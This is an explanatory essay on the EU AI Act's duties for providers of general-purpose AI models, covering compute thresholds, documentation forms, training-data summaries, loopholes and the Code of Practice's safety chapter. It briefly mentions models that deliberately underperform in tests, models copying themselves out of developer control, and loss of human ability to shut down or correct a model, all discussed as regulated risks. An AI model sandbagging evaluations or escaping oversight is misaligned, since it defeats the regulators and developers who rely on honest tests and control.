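# Transparency and documentation duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, and whether they address catastrophic risk

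## Which AI models are covered, and what counts as a catastrophic risk?

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Companies that supply these models in the EU must document them, give specified information about them to regulators and business customers, and publish a summary of their training material. Companies with the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the large-scale risks those models pose, and report on how they have done so. The European Commission's AI Office supervises these companies.

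Many of the chapter's duties involve writing information down and showing it to somebody. How far they could help prevent a catastrophe depends first on which models the chapter covers and which harms it was meant to address.

### Models and systems

A model is the very large set of numbers, called parameters, that training produces. A computer uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A system is a model plus the parts that make it usable. A user interface is the example in recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles. Most of the Act's provisions apply to systems, as Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues point out in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026).

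Suppose a software firm licenses a language model from OpenAI, connects it to a database of job applications and sells the result to employers for sorting CVs. OpenAI is the provider of the model. The software firm is the provider of the system, and also a "downstream provider" because it has built a model into that system. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, defines a provider as anyone who develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under their own name, even free of charge. This applies wherever the company is based, so an American or Chinese developer is a provider once it places a model on the EU market. One company can be the provider of both the model and the system, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. The duties for models then apply on top of those for systems, according to recital 97 at artificialintelligenceact.eu, a reference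 site on the Act.

The law covers models as well as systems because its rules for systems depend on what a system is for. The overview in the European Commission's *AI Act* sets out four levels of risk, from banned practices such as social scoring, through high-risk uses such as CV-sorting and credit scoring, down to uses with limited or minimal risk. A model that can both sort CVs and write malicious code has no obvious place on that scale. A firm that builds a CV-sorting tool on a licensed model also has its own duties, which it cannot meet without knowing something about the model. Any dangerous ability in the model may also appear in every product that other firms build on it.

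The Commission's 2021 proposal contained none of this. General-purpose models were added later because of the rapid spread of generative AI, according to the commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the draft was still under negotiation. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, responded with a plan to extend the high-risk requirements to "general purpose AI systems". The European Parliament wanted separate requirements for what it called foundation models. Then, in November 2023, the governments of France, Germany and Italy opposed new and untried rules for such models. They proposed compulsory self-regulation through codes of conduct, together with compulsory "model cards", short documents that describe a model. After negotiating behind closed doors, the institutions agreed on a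 separate chapter with binding duties, plus codes of practice to fill in the detail. Documentation was among the less contested parts of the agreement, since even the three reluctant governments had been willing to make some of it compulsory.

### The two compute marks

Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently do many distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of products. A company could hardly tell from this definition whether its model qualifies. In July 2025, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) added a numerical guide.

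The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 (a one followed by 23 zeros) floating-point operations and it can generate text or speech, or make images or video from a written prompt. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. The count typically grows in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples, so it reflects both the size of the model and the amount of data. The Commission chose 10^23 because training a model with one billion parameters on a large body of data typically takes about that many operations.

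The compute threshold is a rough guide, and the Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. A model that only transcribes speech, only plays chess or only models the weather does not qualify, even at 10^24 operations. A model below the threshold can still qualify if it is unusually versatile. The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. By the reasoning that excludes narrow models, a model that only designs proteins or viruses would also fall outside the chapter, however dangerous its designs.

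The second threshold is in Article 51 of the Act itself. A model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the first threshold. Using ten times the parameters and ten times the training examples, for instance, would produce that increase. Models with high-impact capabilities are classed as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and their providers have additional duties of risk assessment and reporting. The Commission can adjust the threshold. It can also add a model below the threshold to the class, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

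The rules on which computation counts can decide whether a model near the threshold exceeds it. A provider must include the computation it used to generate artificial training data, unless that data is publicly accessible. If it generated 100 samples and kept the best ten, all 100 count. It may leave out safety testing and, when it distils a smaller model from the outputs of a larger "parent" model, the training of the parent. A distilled model can therefore stay under 10^25 while having much of its parent's ability, and the Commission would then have to rely on its power to designate the model.

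A provider whose model is above the mark may contest the presumption by arguing that the model does not have high-impact capabilities, but it bears the burden of proof. The European Commission does not accept safeguards as an argument. A dangerous model with good safeguards stays in the class, though the safeguards count towards the provider's duty to reduce the risk. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the case.

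"High-impact" is a relative term, however. Article 3 defines it as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that level to rise over time. A provider could then argue that a new model no longer qualifies, even though it can do everything that put an earlier model in the class. But a model can still give the same help to someone making a weapon after a competitor releases a better one. A fixed level of danger would seem a more natural test for a law about catastrophes, and the power to designate models only partly makes up for the lack of one.

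### Systemic, catastrophic and existential risk

The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", from the model into the products and services that depend on it. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

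The legislators illustrated the idea in *Recital 110*, which the European Commission publishes alongside the articles. Their examples include:

- major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and serious harm to public health;
- lower barriers to developing or using chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- offensive cyber capabilities, and interference with critical infrastructure;
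- loss of control over models that do not follow human intent, and models that copy themselves or train other models;
- harm to democratic processes, disinformation and loss of privacy;
- illegal or discriminatory content, and harmful bias.

The last risk listed in the recital is that a single event could set off a chain reaction that seriously harms up to an entire city, field of activity or community. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding, and this list is explicitly open-ended.

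Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death or comparable destruction. Existential risk is the part of it that threatens humanity's survival or its future. An engineered epidemic that killed a million people would be a catastrophe, but humanity would recover. Human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI systems would be an existential catastrophe. The AI Act has no separate category for either kind of risk, whereas a California statute defines catastrophic risk.

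The Act's category of systemic risk is in most respects much wider. A chatbot that spread a subtle racial bias through thousands of products could pose a systemic risk even if nobody died. Such harms deserve attention, but including them means that a provider can do a lot of work on systemic risk in good faith without addressing catastrophic risk. The Act includes existential risk only by implication. The largest harm the legislators named is one affecting a city, but the recital's examples of uncontrolled and self-replicating models are the ones people worried about extinction usually have in mind, and a threat to humanity is plainly a threat to "society as a whole".

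In other respects the category is too narrow to cover every AI catastrophe, since one could begin with a specialised biology model rather than a general-purpose one. The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, according to the consolidated text of July 2026 in *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. The same text exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions.

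That last exemption is in tension with the rest of the chapter. The European Commission considers a model's life to begin with its first large training run and expects providers to assess systemic risks from then on, so a company that intends to sell a model in the EU can have duties long before it does so. It is less clear what duties a company has if it trains a very capable model and keeps it in its own laboratories. Recital 97 contains an exception for models in purely internal use, but the legislators added that models with systemic risk should always remain subject to the relevant obligations. How courts reconcile these passages matters a good deal if the worst accidents are likely to begin inside laboratories.

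### Three acts under one word

"Transparency" covers three different acts. A provider can keep a record, for example of how it trained and tested a model. It can give that record to a particular recipient, such as the AI Office or a customer, usually in confidence. Or it can publish the record.

The duties on models require disclosure to the AI Office, downstream providers and the public, but in very unequal amounts. All providers except some providers of open-source models must draw up technical documentation and keep it current. They must give it to the AI Office on request. Downstream providers receive a version with the information they need to use the model. The Act itself entitles the public to little beyond the summary of training content.

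The difference matters for safety because each act gives information to different people. An internal record can make engineers more careful, and investigators can use it after an accident, but it gives people outside the company no warning. The AI Office can order changes based on a confidential report, if its staff read and understand it. Publishing the information makes it available to independent experts, but also to competitors and anyone looking for a weakness to exploit.

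### When the duties apply

The duties for models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself, order corrective measures and impose fines.

Providers of models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission does not require them to retrain those models, and if information about old training data is missing or too burdensome to recover, they may disclose and justify the gap. The Commission also treats a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model, so a version released in 2026 but built on an older training run may still have until August 2027. Few models from before August 2025 are at the frontier now, so the long deadline matters for catastrophic risk mainly where such newer versions are still in use.

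The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, revised the Act in the summer of 2026. It postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change the dates for general-purpose AI models.

### The Code of Practice

The Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, for example, but like its other duties, this one is stated in general terms, with little detail on how to meet it. The Commission published a more detailed Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Independent experts drafted it with contributions from companies, researchers and civil society groups. Of its three chapters, those on transparency and copyright are meant for all providers, and the one on safety and security is meant for the few whose models carry systemic risk. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu,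 2025) summarises each commitment in plain language.

The Code is a voluntary way for providers to show that they meet mandatory duties. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* records that the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is adequate. If a provider signs and uses the Code to demonstrate compliance, the Commission will focus on whether it keeps its commitments, and may count those commitments in the provider's favour when setting a fine. A provider that does not sign must show compliance by other means, such as comparing its own measures with the Code's point by point, and can expect more requests for information. However, signing does not prove compliance. Only a formal European technical standard would create a legal presumption of compliance, and the Code is meant as a stopgap until one exists.

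Until July 2026, the Commission could also give the Code "general validity" throughout the EU, which might have bound companies that never signed it. The EU removed that power when it rewrote the relevant paragraph of Article 56 in the Digital Omnibus.

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 full signatories to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and smaller firms such as Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and Cohere. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. The safety chapter is relevant only to signatories with models in the systemic-risk class, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of how widely the code addresses catastrophic risk.

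Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI were not on the list of signatories. PPC Land had reported Meta's refusal in July 2025, in *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. All four companies have the same statutory duties as the signatories for any general-purpose model they place on the EU market, but none has promised to meet them in the way the Code sets out.

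## What must every provider document and disclose?

Article 53 of the AI Act places four duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. The text as consolidated on 27 July 2026, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, has no passage marked as amended by the Digital Omnibus. A provider must:

- (a) draw up technical documentation of the model, keep it current, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
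- (b) supply documentation to downstream providers that intend to build the model into their systems;
- (c) adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- (d) publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training.

Two annexes set the minimum contents of the documents under (a) and (b). Section 1 of *Annex XI* covers the documents for the authorities. It requires a general description of the model (its intended tasks, release date, architecture, number of parameters and licence) and a more detailed account of how the provider designed and trained it, including the data, computation and energy used. The level of detail may vary with "the size and risk profile of the model".

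Downstream providers are entitled to a shorter list of information. The European Commission's *Annex XII* requires the model's provider to tell them what the model is for, how it connects to other software and hardware, how much input it accepts, and, in general terms, what data it was trained on. Under Article 53, this information must also give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. The provider may still protect its trade secrets, and Article 53 has no rule for cases where that protection conflicts with the duty to inform.

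The copyright policy matters least for catastrophic risk. A 2019 EU directive lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the rightsholder has opted out, for example through a machine-readable notice on a website. The Act requires providers to have a policy for detecting and respecting those opt-outs, but not to publish it. The Code's copyright chapter also commits signatories to adopt safeguards against infringing output and provide a contact point for complaints (Gil Gasiola, 2025).

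### The Model Documentation Form

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) combines points (a) and (b) in a single form. Signatories commit to recording at least the information on this form by the time they release a model, though they may use another format. Crosses beside each entry show whether it is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers.

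Signatories should give downstream providers the form entries meant for them without waiting for a request. Authorities receive the entries meant for them only after the AI Office requests them, so a completed form may go unread by officials for years. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, and may cover only what is strictly necessary for the AI Office's work at the time. National authorities, which supervise high-risk systems such as recruitment software, must request entries through the AI Office.

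The chapter also gives signatories 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances, to supply further information that a downstream provider needs to understand the model or comply with the Act. The AI Office sets a deadline in each of its own requests. Signatories must update the documentation when the facts change and keep earlier versions until ten years after the model's release, so an investigator could later check what a company had recorded before an accident. Article 53 contains neither the 14-day nor the ten-year period, and companies that have not signed the chapter, such as Meta and xAI, are not bound by the 14-day limit.

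Most entries on the *Model Documentation Form* are short. All three groups of readers get the provider's legal name, the model's name and release dates, the name of any earlier model the provider built it from, and a description of the architecture (recommended length 20 words). Only the authorities get evidence of authenticity, such as a hash (a digital fingerprint of the model file), and a description of the design and the reasons for it (recommended length 100 words).

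The authorities receive a list of every channel through which customers can obtain the model, including the level of access, which can range from sending the model questions to downloading its parameters. Downstream providers receive a list of the channels open to them and the type of licence. All recipients see the acceptable use policy, the intended or prohibited uses, and the kinds of system that the model suits or does not suit. Only downstream providers receive instructions for integrating the model and details of any special hardware or software it needs.

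The account of the training process is for the authorities. The provider has about 400 words to describe the stages and methods of training, and about 200 to explain its main choices. The data entries that downstream providers see cover the types of data, the broad categories of origin (web crawling, user data and so on) and the methods of cleaning and filtering. The authorities also see how the provider obtained the data, how much there was, which fields and languages it covered, and what the provider did to detect unsuitable sources and biases. The entries on computation and energy are also for the authorities.

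*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026), which draws on work with a bank's software developers and compliance staff, argues that a business building on someone else's model may lack the evidence it needs to show that its own product is lawful. The information in Annex XII is nearly a subset of that in Annex XI, though not a strict one as the paper claims, because Annex XII also covers software versions and maximum input sizes. These extra items help an engineer connect a model but are of little use in judging its dangers. A business that wants to know how the provider trained the model, or why it made its design choices, has to ask. The right to an answer within 14 days helps, although the provider can still refuse to reveal trade secrets.

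### The public summary of training data

Every provider must summarise its training content using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), whether or not it has signed the Code. By the time the model reaches the EU market, the provider must publish the summary on its website and alongside the model wherever it distributes the model publicly. A provider that trains the model on additional data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data make a material difference. A provider whose summary is missing or defective can be fined up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

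In the first part of the template, the provider must identify itself and the model, and give the volume of each kind of data in one of three bands. Text is measured in tokens, which are short pieces of text, often parts of words. The bands for text are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. The top of the middle band is ten thousand times the bottom. The provider must also give the latest date of data collection and describe the types of content and the languages.

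The second part covers sources, in more detail for some than for others:

- **Public datasets:** the provider names and links to each large one, meaning any that exceeds 3% of all the public datasets of that kind used in training. It describes the rest in general terms.
- **Licensed data:** it discloses only that it has licences from rightsholders, and whether they cover text, images, audio or video.
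- **Other private datasets:** it names the main ones if they are already publicly known.
- **Scraped websites:** it names its crawlers, describes how they behaved and when, and lists the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
- **User data:** it discloses whether it trained on people's interactions with the model or its other products, and describes those products.
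- **Synthetic data:** it names any general-purpose model on the market whose outputs it used for training, and gives information about any other model it used in this way.

The third part covers respect for copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content. Providers do not have to list individual works or reveal the proportions in which they mixed their sources. The law firm WilmerHale noted in *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template For Public Disclosure Of AI Training Data* (2025) that the domain list is ambiguous, because the template does not define whether the "size of the content scraped" means file size, the number of tokens or something else. A photo-sharing site could rank far above a scientific journal by file size but below it by number of tokens.

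The European Commission designed the summary mainly for copyright holders and people whose personal data a provider may have used. It also hopes the summary will make markets more competitive and help businesses check how diverse the data are. The purpose closest to safety is helping researchers study a model's limitations and the "potential risks and harms associated with the data used".

### A worked example

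Suppose that a European company sells access to a text model called Heron, with 20 billion parameters, which it has trained on 30 trillion tokens. Heron is invented, but the way of estimating its training computation is standard. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The total is therefore about

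6 × (2 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^24 operations.

Heron's training compute is 36 times the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose model, but about a third of the 10^25 floating-point operations at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Its provider must therefore meet the duties in Article 53, but not the additional duties for models with systemic risk unless the Commission designates Heron as one.

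Suppose also that the company used 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Training would have taken about 52 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and the rest of the server, it would have used about 3,500 megawatt-hours of electricity. The main entries would then look like this:

| Entry | AI Office, on request | National authorities, on request | Downstream providers | Public summary |
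|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Transformer | Transformer | Transformer | Not required |
| Parameters | 2.0 × 10^10 | 15–50 billion | 15–50 billion | Not required |
| Intended uses | Office work, translation, programming | Same | Same | Not required |
| Training process | About 400 words | About 400 words | Not included | Not required |
| Origin of data | Web crawling, public datasets, synthetic data | Same | Same | Same, with large public datasets and top domains named |
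| Amount of data | 3.0 × 10^13 tokens | 3 × 10^13 tokens | Not included | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Computation | 3.6 × 10^24 operations | 10^24 operations | Not included | Not required |
| Training time | 52 days; 10^5 chip-days | 1–3 months | Not included | Not required |
| Energy | 3,500 MWh | 3,500 MWh | Not included | Not required |

A reader worried about biological weapons would want to know whether Heron can help someone without specialist training make a dangerous pathogen, and how well its safeguards prevent that. None of the entries covers either point. The acceptable use policy probably forbids work on weapons, but it only sets rules for customers and provides no evidence of what the model can do.

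The most promising entry is the one on unsuitable data sources, where the company could record any removal of papers on making viruses more transmissible. But a company that had never thought about biology could also complete this entry truthfully. The Form's examples of unsuitable material are illegal content, child sexual abuse material, intimate images shared without consent, and personal data whose use would be unlawful, and a legally published virology paper is none of these.

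The public summary might reveal slightly more. If its list of domains included a biology preprint server, an expert could infer that the training data contained a good deal of virology. That would be weak evidence that the model could help an attacker, since almost any model trained on 30 trillion tokens will have some virology in its data, and its usefulness also depends on later stages of training.

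The entry on synthetic data could be more useful because it can reveal distillation. If the company had trained Heron on the outputs of a far stronger model already on the market, it would have to name that model publicly. The AI Office could use such entries to choose which smaller models to examine. It can request information beyond the Form and evaluate a model itself.

### The missing evaluation results

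Point (a) of Article 53 appears to require more than the Form contains. The technical documentation it requires includes the model's "training and testing process and the results of its evaluation", but the Form has no entry for test results.

The structure of Annex XI explains this. Section 1, which applies to all providers, covers the data used for testing, but evaluation results appear only in section 2, which applies to models with systemic risk. The Form draws on section 1 and Annex XII and leaves section 2 to the Code's safety chapter, under which providers submit Model Reports.

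One reading of the mismatch is that the annex spells out what the article means, so an ordinary provider need not document evaluation results at all. Another is that the annex sets only a minimum, because the article requires the annex's contents "at a minimum" and mentions evaluation results without an exception for less capable models. The second reading seems to fit the wording better, since the first gives that mention no effect for most providers. If the second is right, Heron's provider could complete every line of the Form and still not comply with the law. The Transparency Chapter allows for this by stating that adherence to the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

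Even the stricter reading would do little about biological weapons, because Article 53 does not specify which evaluations a provider must run. Scores in mathematics and translation might satisfy it.

The phrase "foreseeable unintended outcomes" comes from the EU AI Act's documentation requirements for high-risk systems. It is not in the consolidated Article 53, Annex XI or Annex XII, although Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, writes that Article 53 requires providers to document such outcomes.

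### Open-source models

If the company had released Heron as an open-source model, it would have fewer duties. Article 53(2) removes the duties in points (a) and (b) for models under a free and open-source licence that lets others access, use, modify and distribute them. The model's parameters and information on its architecture and use must also be public. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

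The copyright policy and the training-data summary remain compulsory. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers its openly released model Apertus 1.5, uses the same template that a commercial provider would use.

The European Commission interprets the exemption fairly narrowly in its July 2025 guidelines. A licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or restricts companies with very large numbers of users. A provider that charges for access to the model also loses the exemption. Teichmann reports that it is still unclear how open a model must be, and warns that a broad exemption could leave powerful models outside the documentation rules.

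He explains the exemption by saying that a developer cannot supervise what others do with a model's parameters once it has released them. This is a good reason not to hold the developer responsible for every later use, but a weaker one for excusing it from documenting the training, which it did control. The exemption is awkward for biological risk because users can remove an open model's safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. But outside researchers can test an open model directly, and their results would be better evidence of its abilities than anything on the Form, so the exemption's drawbacks are greatest when nobody runs those tests.

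### Models that someone else has modified

Many businesses train an existing model further for their own field. Under the guidelines, such a business becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the European Commission looks for a modification that takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. A business that becomes a provider in this way documents only its own changes and names the original model. Its training-data summary covers only the new data.

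For Heron, a third of the original computation is 1.2 × 10^24 operations. Suppose a customer trains Heron further on 10 billion tokens of virology papers. By the same formula, this takes 1.2 × 10^21 operations, a thousandth of that threshold. The customer would normally have no duties as a model provider, and Heron's original provider would have no duty to document a change someone else made. The AI Office could still argue that the model's capabilities had changed significantly, since the threshold is only indicative, but it would first have to find out about the modification.

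The customer might not know the threshold, because the Form does not tell downstream providers how much computation the original model used. The customer could request this figure on the ground that it needs the information to comply with the Act. If it cannot obtain or estimate the figure, the threshold under the guidelines is a third of 10^23 operations, or a third of 10^25 if the original model carries systemic risk. The virology model would be well below even the lower threshold.

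In June 2026, almost a year after the guidelines appeared, Teichmann still considered it unclear when a modifier becomes a provider. He suggests looking at how much the modification changes the model's behaviour, or whether it turns the model to a high-risk use. A behavioural criterion would be harder to apply than a fraction, because someone would have to test the model, but it would be much more likely to cover the virology model.

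### Loopholes in the Act and gaps in the Code

The legal scholars Veale and Quintais (2025), in *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, found that the scope of these provisions may "create loopholes for regulatory avoidance". They point to open-source models, fine-tuning and non-commercial models. The non-commercial loophole arises because the Act's duties depend on a model being placed on the market, which the Act defines as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. A research institute that gives a model away could argue that it has no duties under Article 53, not even the duty to publish a training-data summary.

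Fine-tuning is another way to avoid the rules. If three firms in turn each added 30% of a model's original training computation, they would nearly double the total. Each could argue that it did not have to provide documentation because its own share was below a third.

Veale and Quintais also found "significant omissions and misstatements" in the Code, some of which may put companies that rely on it at risk of breaking the law. Annex XII entitles downstream providers to the number of parameters, but the Form gives them only a range, a smaller discrepancy than the missing evaluation results. Punzi and colleagues likewise conclude that the Code does little to close the Act's information gaps for downstream businesses.

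The nearest thing to an official reply is the European Commission and AI Board's endorsement of the Code, which predates Veale and Quintais's paper and so does not address its specific criticisms. A defender of the Code could fairly say that its drafters had no power to extend the annexes, and that a long form would burden small companies whose models pose little danger.

Some of the disagreement comes from the Act itself. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), the commentary's general editor, Christoph Winter, said that many of the most consequential provisions on general-purpose AI "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation".

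The Commission could fill some of the gaps without a court ruling or a new law, because Article 53(6) empowers it to amend Annexes XI and XII in light of technological developments. It could add an entry on tests for dangerous capabilities to section 1 of Annex XI, and that entry would apply to models like Heron. Openly released models below the systemic-risk threshold would remain exempt, because their exemption is in Article 53 itself.

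## What more must providers of the most capable models report?

Heron's provider could complete the Model Documentation Form without testing whether the model can help somebody make a pathogen. However, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to look for large-scale dangers and reduce them. The Code's Safety and Security Chapter sets out one way to do this, which includes sending reports to the AI Office without being asked.

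### Notifying the Commission

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model gaining high-impact capabilities, or of learning that the model will have them. The notice must include supporting information, which will often be little more than a figure for training computation. If the provider does not give notice but the Commission learns of the model another way, the Commission can designate it.

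Take a successor to the invented Heron, with 100 billion parameters and 40 trillion tokens of training data. By the same formula as before, its training needs

6 × (10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations,

which is more than twice the threshold for systemic risk. The company can do this sum before training begins, so the two weeks would probably run from the day it settles on the plan. On 10,000 of the chips it used for Heron, training would last about ten weeks, and the Commission would know about the model for most of that time. But it would not know what the model could do, since the company would not know either.

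The Commission must publish a list of the models in the class, although it may withhold trade secrets. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new, objective and detailed reasons.

### The four duties in Article 55

Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces Article 55 as it stood in July 2026. On top of the duties in Article 53, a provider must:

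- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use;
- track, document and report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately against cyberattack.

Only Article 55's duty on incidents is mainly about reporting. A company that fully disclosed a grave danger in its model to the AI Office but released the model unchanged would still break Article 55, because the article also requires providers to mitigate such risks. It does not specify, however, how much risk may remain after mitigation.

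Section 2 of *Annex XI* requires providers of the most capable models to add to their technical documentation. They must describe their evaluation strategies and results in detail, including the criteria, the metrics and how they looked for the model's limitations. Where applicable, they must also describe their adversarial testing, adaptations such as fine-tuning, and how the software components fit together.

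Providers must give the AI Office this documentation only if it asks. Article 55 and the annex do not require providers to submit their test results before release. That commitment comes from the Code, so a company that has not signed it, such as Meta or DeepSeek, does not have to file a Model Report.

### The safety framework

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, divide the Safety and Security Chapter into ten commitments. The first is to adopt a safety framework, a standing document on how the company manages systemic risk across its models. It must explain:

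- at what points in a model's life the company will run quick checks, for example after a given amount of training;
- which levels of risk, called tiers, it distinguishes, and broadly which safeguards each tier would need;
- when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached;
- who is responsible for managing the risks;
- whether outsiders, including governments, have any influence on its decisions to proceed.

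The company may give its forecast of when a model will reach a higher tier as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must state its assumptions. The forecast could help a regulator prepare for models that do not yet exist, for example by starting to look for biologists when a company expects to reach its next biological tier within a year.

A company must assess its framework at least every 12 months after releasing a model, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is inadequate. The assessment must cover any times the company departed from the framework, and why. The company must also give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework, and of each update, within five business days of approving it.

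### The four risks that every signatory must assess

A signatory has to search for any systemic risk its model might pose. Whatever else it finds, it must always assess four:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, where a model enables an attack or accident, for instance by making a weapon much easier to build or much more destructive.
- Loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
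- Cyber offence, where a model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, including on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation, where a model is used to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

This list makes up for some of the Act's vagueness about "systemic risk". A signatory cannot devote all its effort to bias and disinformation and leave out biological weapons. The first three risks could each lead directly to mass death, and manipulation could do so less directly, for example by helping to start a war.

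The Code requires signatories to assess the risk of loss of control, but Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, found that it gives "little concrete guidance on mitigation" and does not discuss measures such as emergency stops. This is a fair criticism of the main text, although an appendix on security lists sandboxes (isolated computing environments) as a way to stop a model from copying itself out of the company's control. Signatories may use another measure if it achieves the same objective.

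### From test results to a decision

For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, gathers background information, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It may give the estimate in numbers or in words such as "moderate" or "critical".

The tests have to draw out the model's full abilities. Testers should be at least as good at this as the people who might misuse the model, and should guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. Where appropriate, they need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough time, and the Chapter gives at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations.

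The company then compares the results with its risk tiers. These must be measurable and defined in terms of the model's capabilities, and at least one must be above anything the model has reached. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, illustrates this in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer. A model reaches the example's cyber tier when it can solve, half of the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the developer would need security that could stop most malicious attackers from stealing it. Before releasing it, the developer would have to check the identity of customers who wanted its advanced hacking abilities. METR warns that these safeguards may not be sufficient, and the Code prescribes neither the safeguards nor the eight-hour threshold.

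A model that reaches a tier may still go on sale if the company judges its safeguards good enough. The company must leave a safety margin in case tests miss something, the model later improves, or users get around the safeguards. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but gives no figure, so the company chooses among margins that sound prudent. For example, if a model can solve five-hour challenges half of the time, a company using a margin of 1.5 would treat it as a 7.5-hour model, just below METR's tier. With a margin of 2, the company would treat it as a ten-hour model and apply the stronger safeguards.

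Finally, a signatory commits to proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. The ordinary documentation duties include no similar commitment.

### What goes into a Model Report

The company submits a Model Report to the AI Office for each model, or occasionally for several closely related ones. The report must mainly justify, in detail, why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins (Measure 7.2). The company must also describe how it decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

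The report must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For example, if a company argued that its model is safe because a filter blocks questions about making viruses more transmissible, it would have to list the discovery of a reliable way around the filter as a condition. If somebody later published such a method, the company would have to update its report, and the AI Office would already know that the original argument had failed. Listing these conditions is especially useful to officials who cannot repeat the company's tests.

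Measure 7.3 requires the company to supply all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, explain how it ran and scored the tests, and compare the scores with human performance where applicable. The company must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities.

For each relevant evaluation, the report must include at least five random samples of the test inputs and the model's outputs. These let an official see what a score doesn't show, such as why a model failed a task. It may have lacked the knowledge, it may have refused, or the testing software may have crashed, and only the first reason is reassuring about the model's capabilities.

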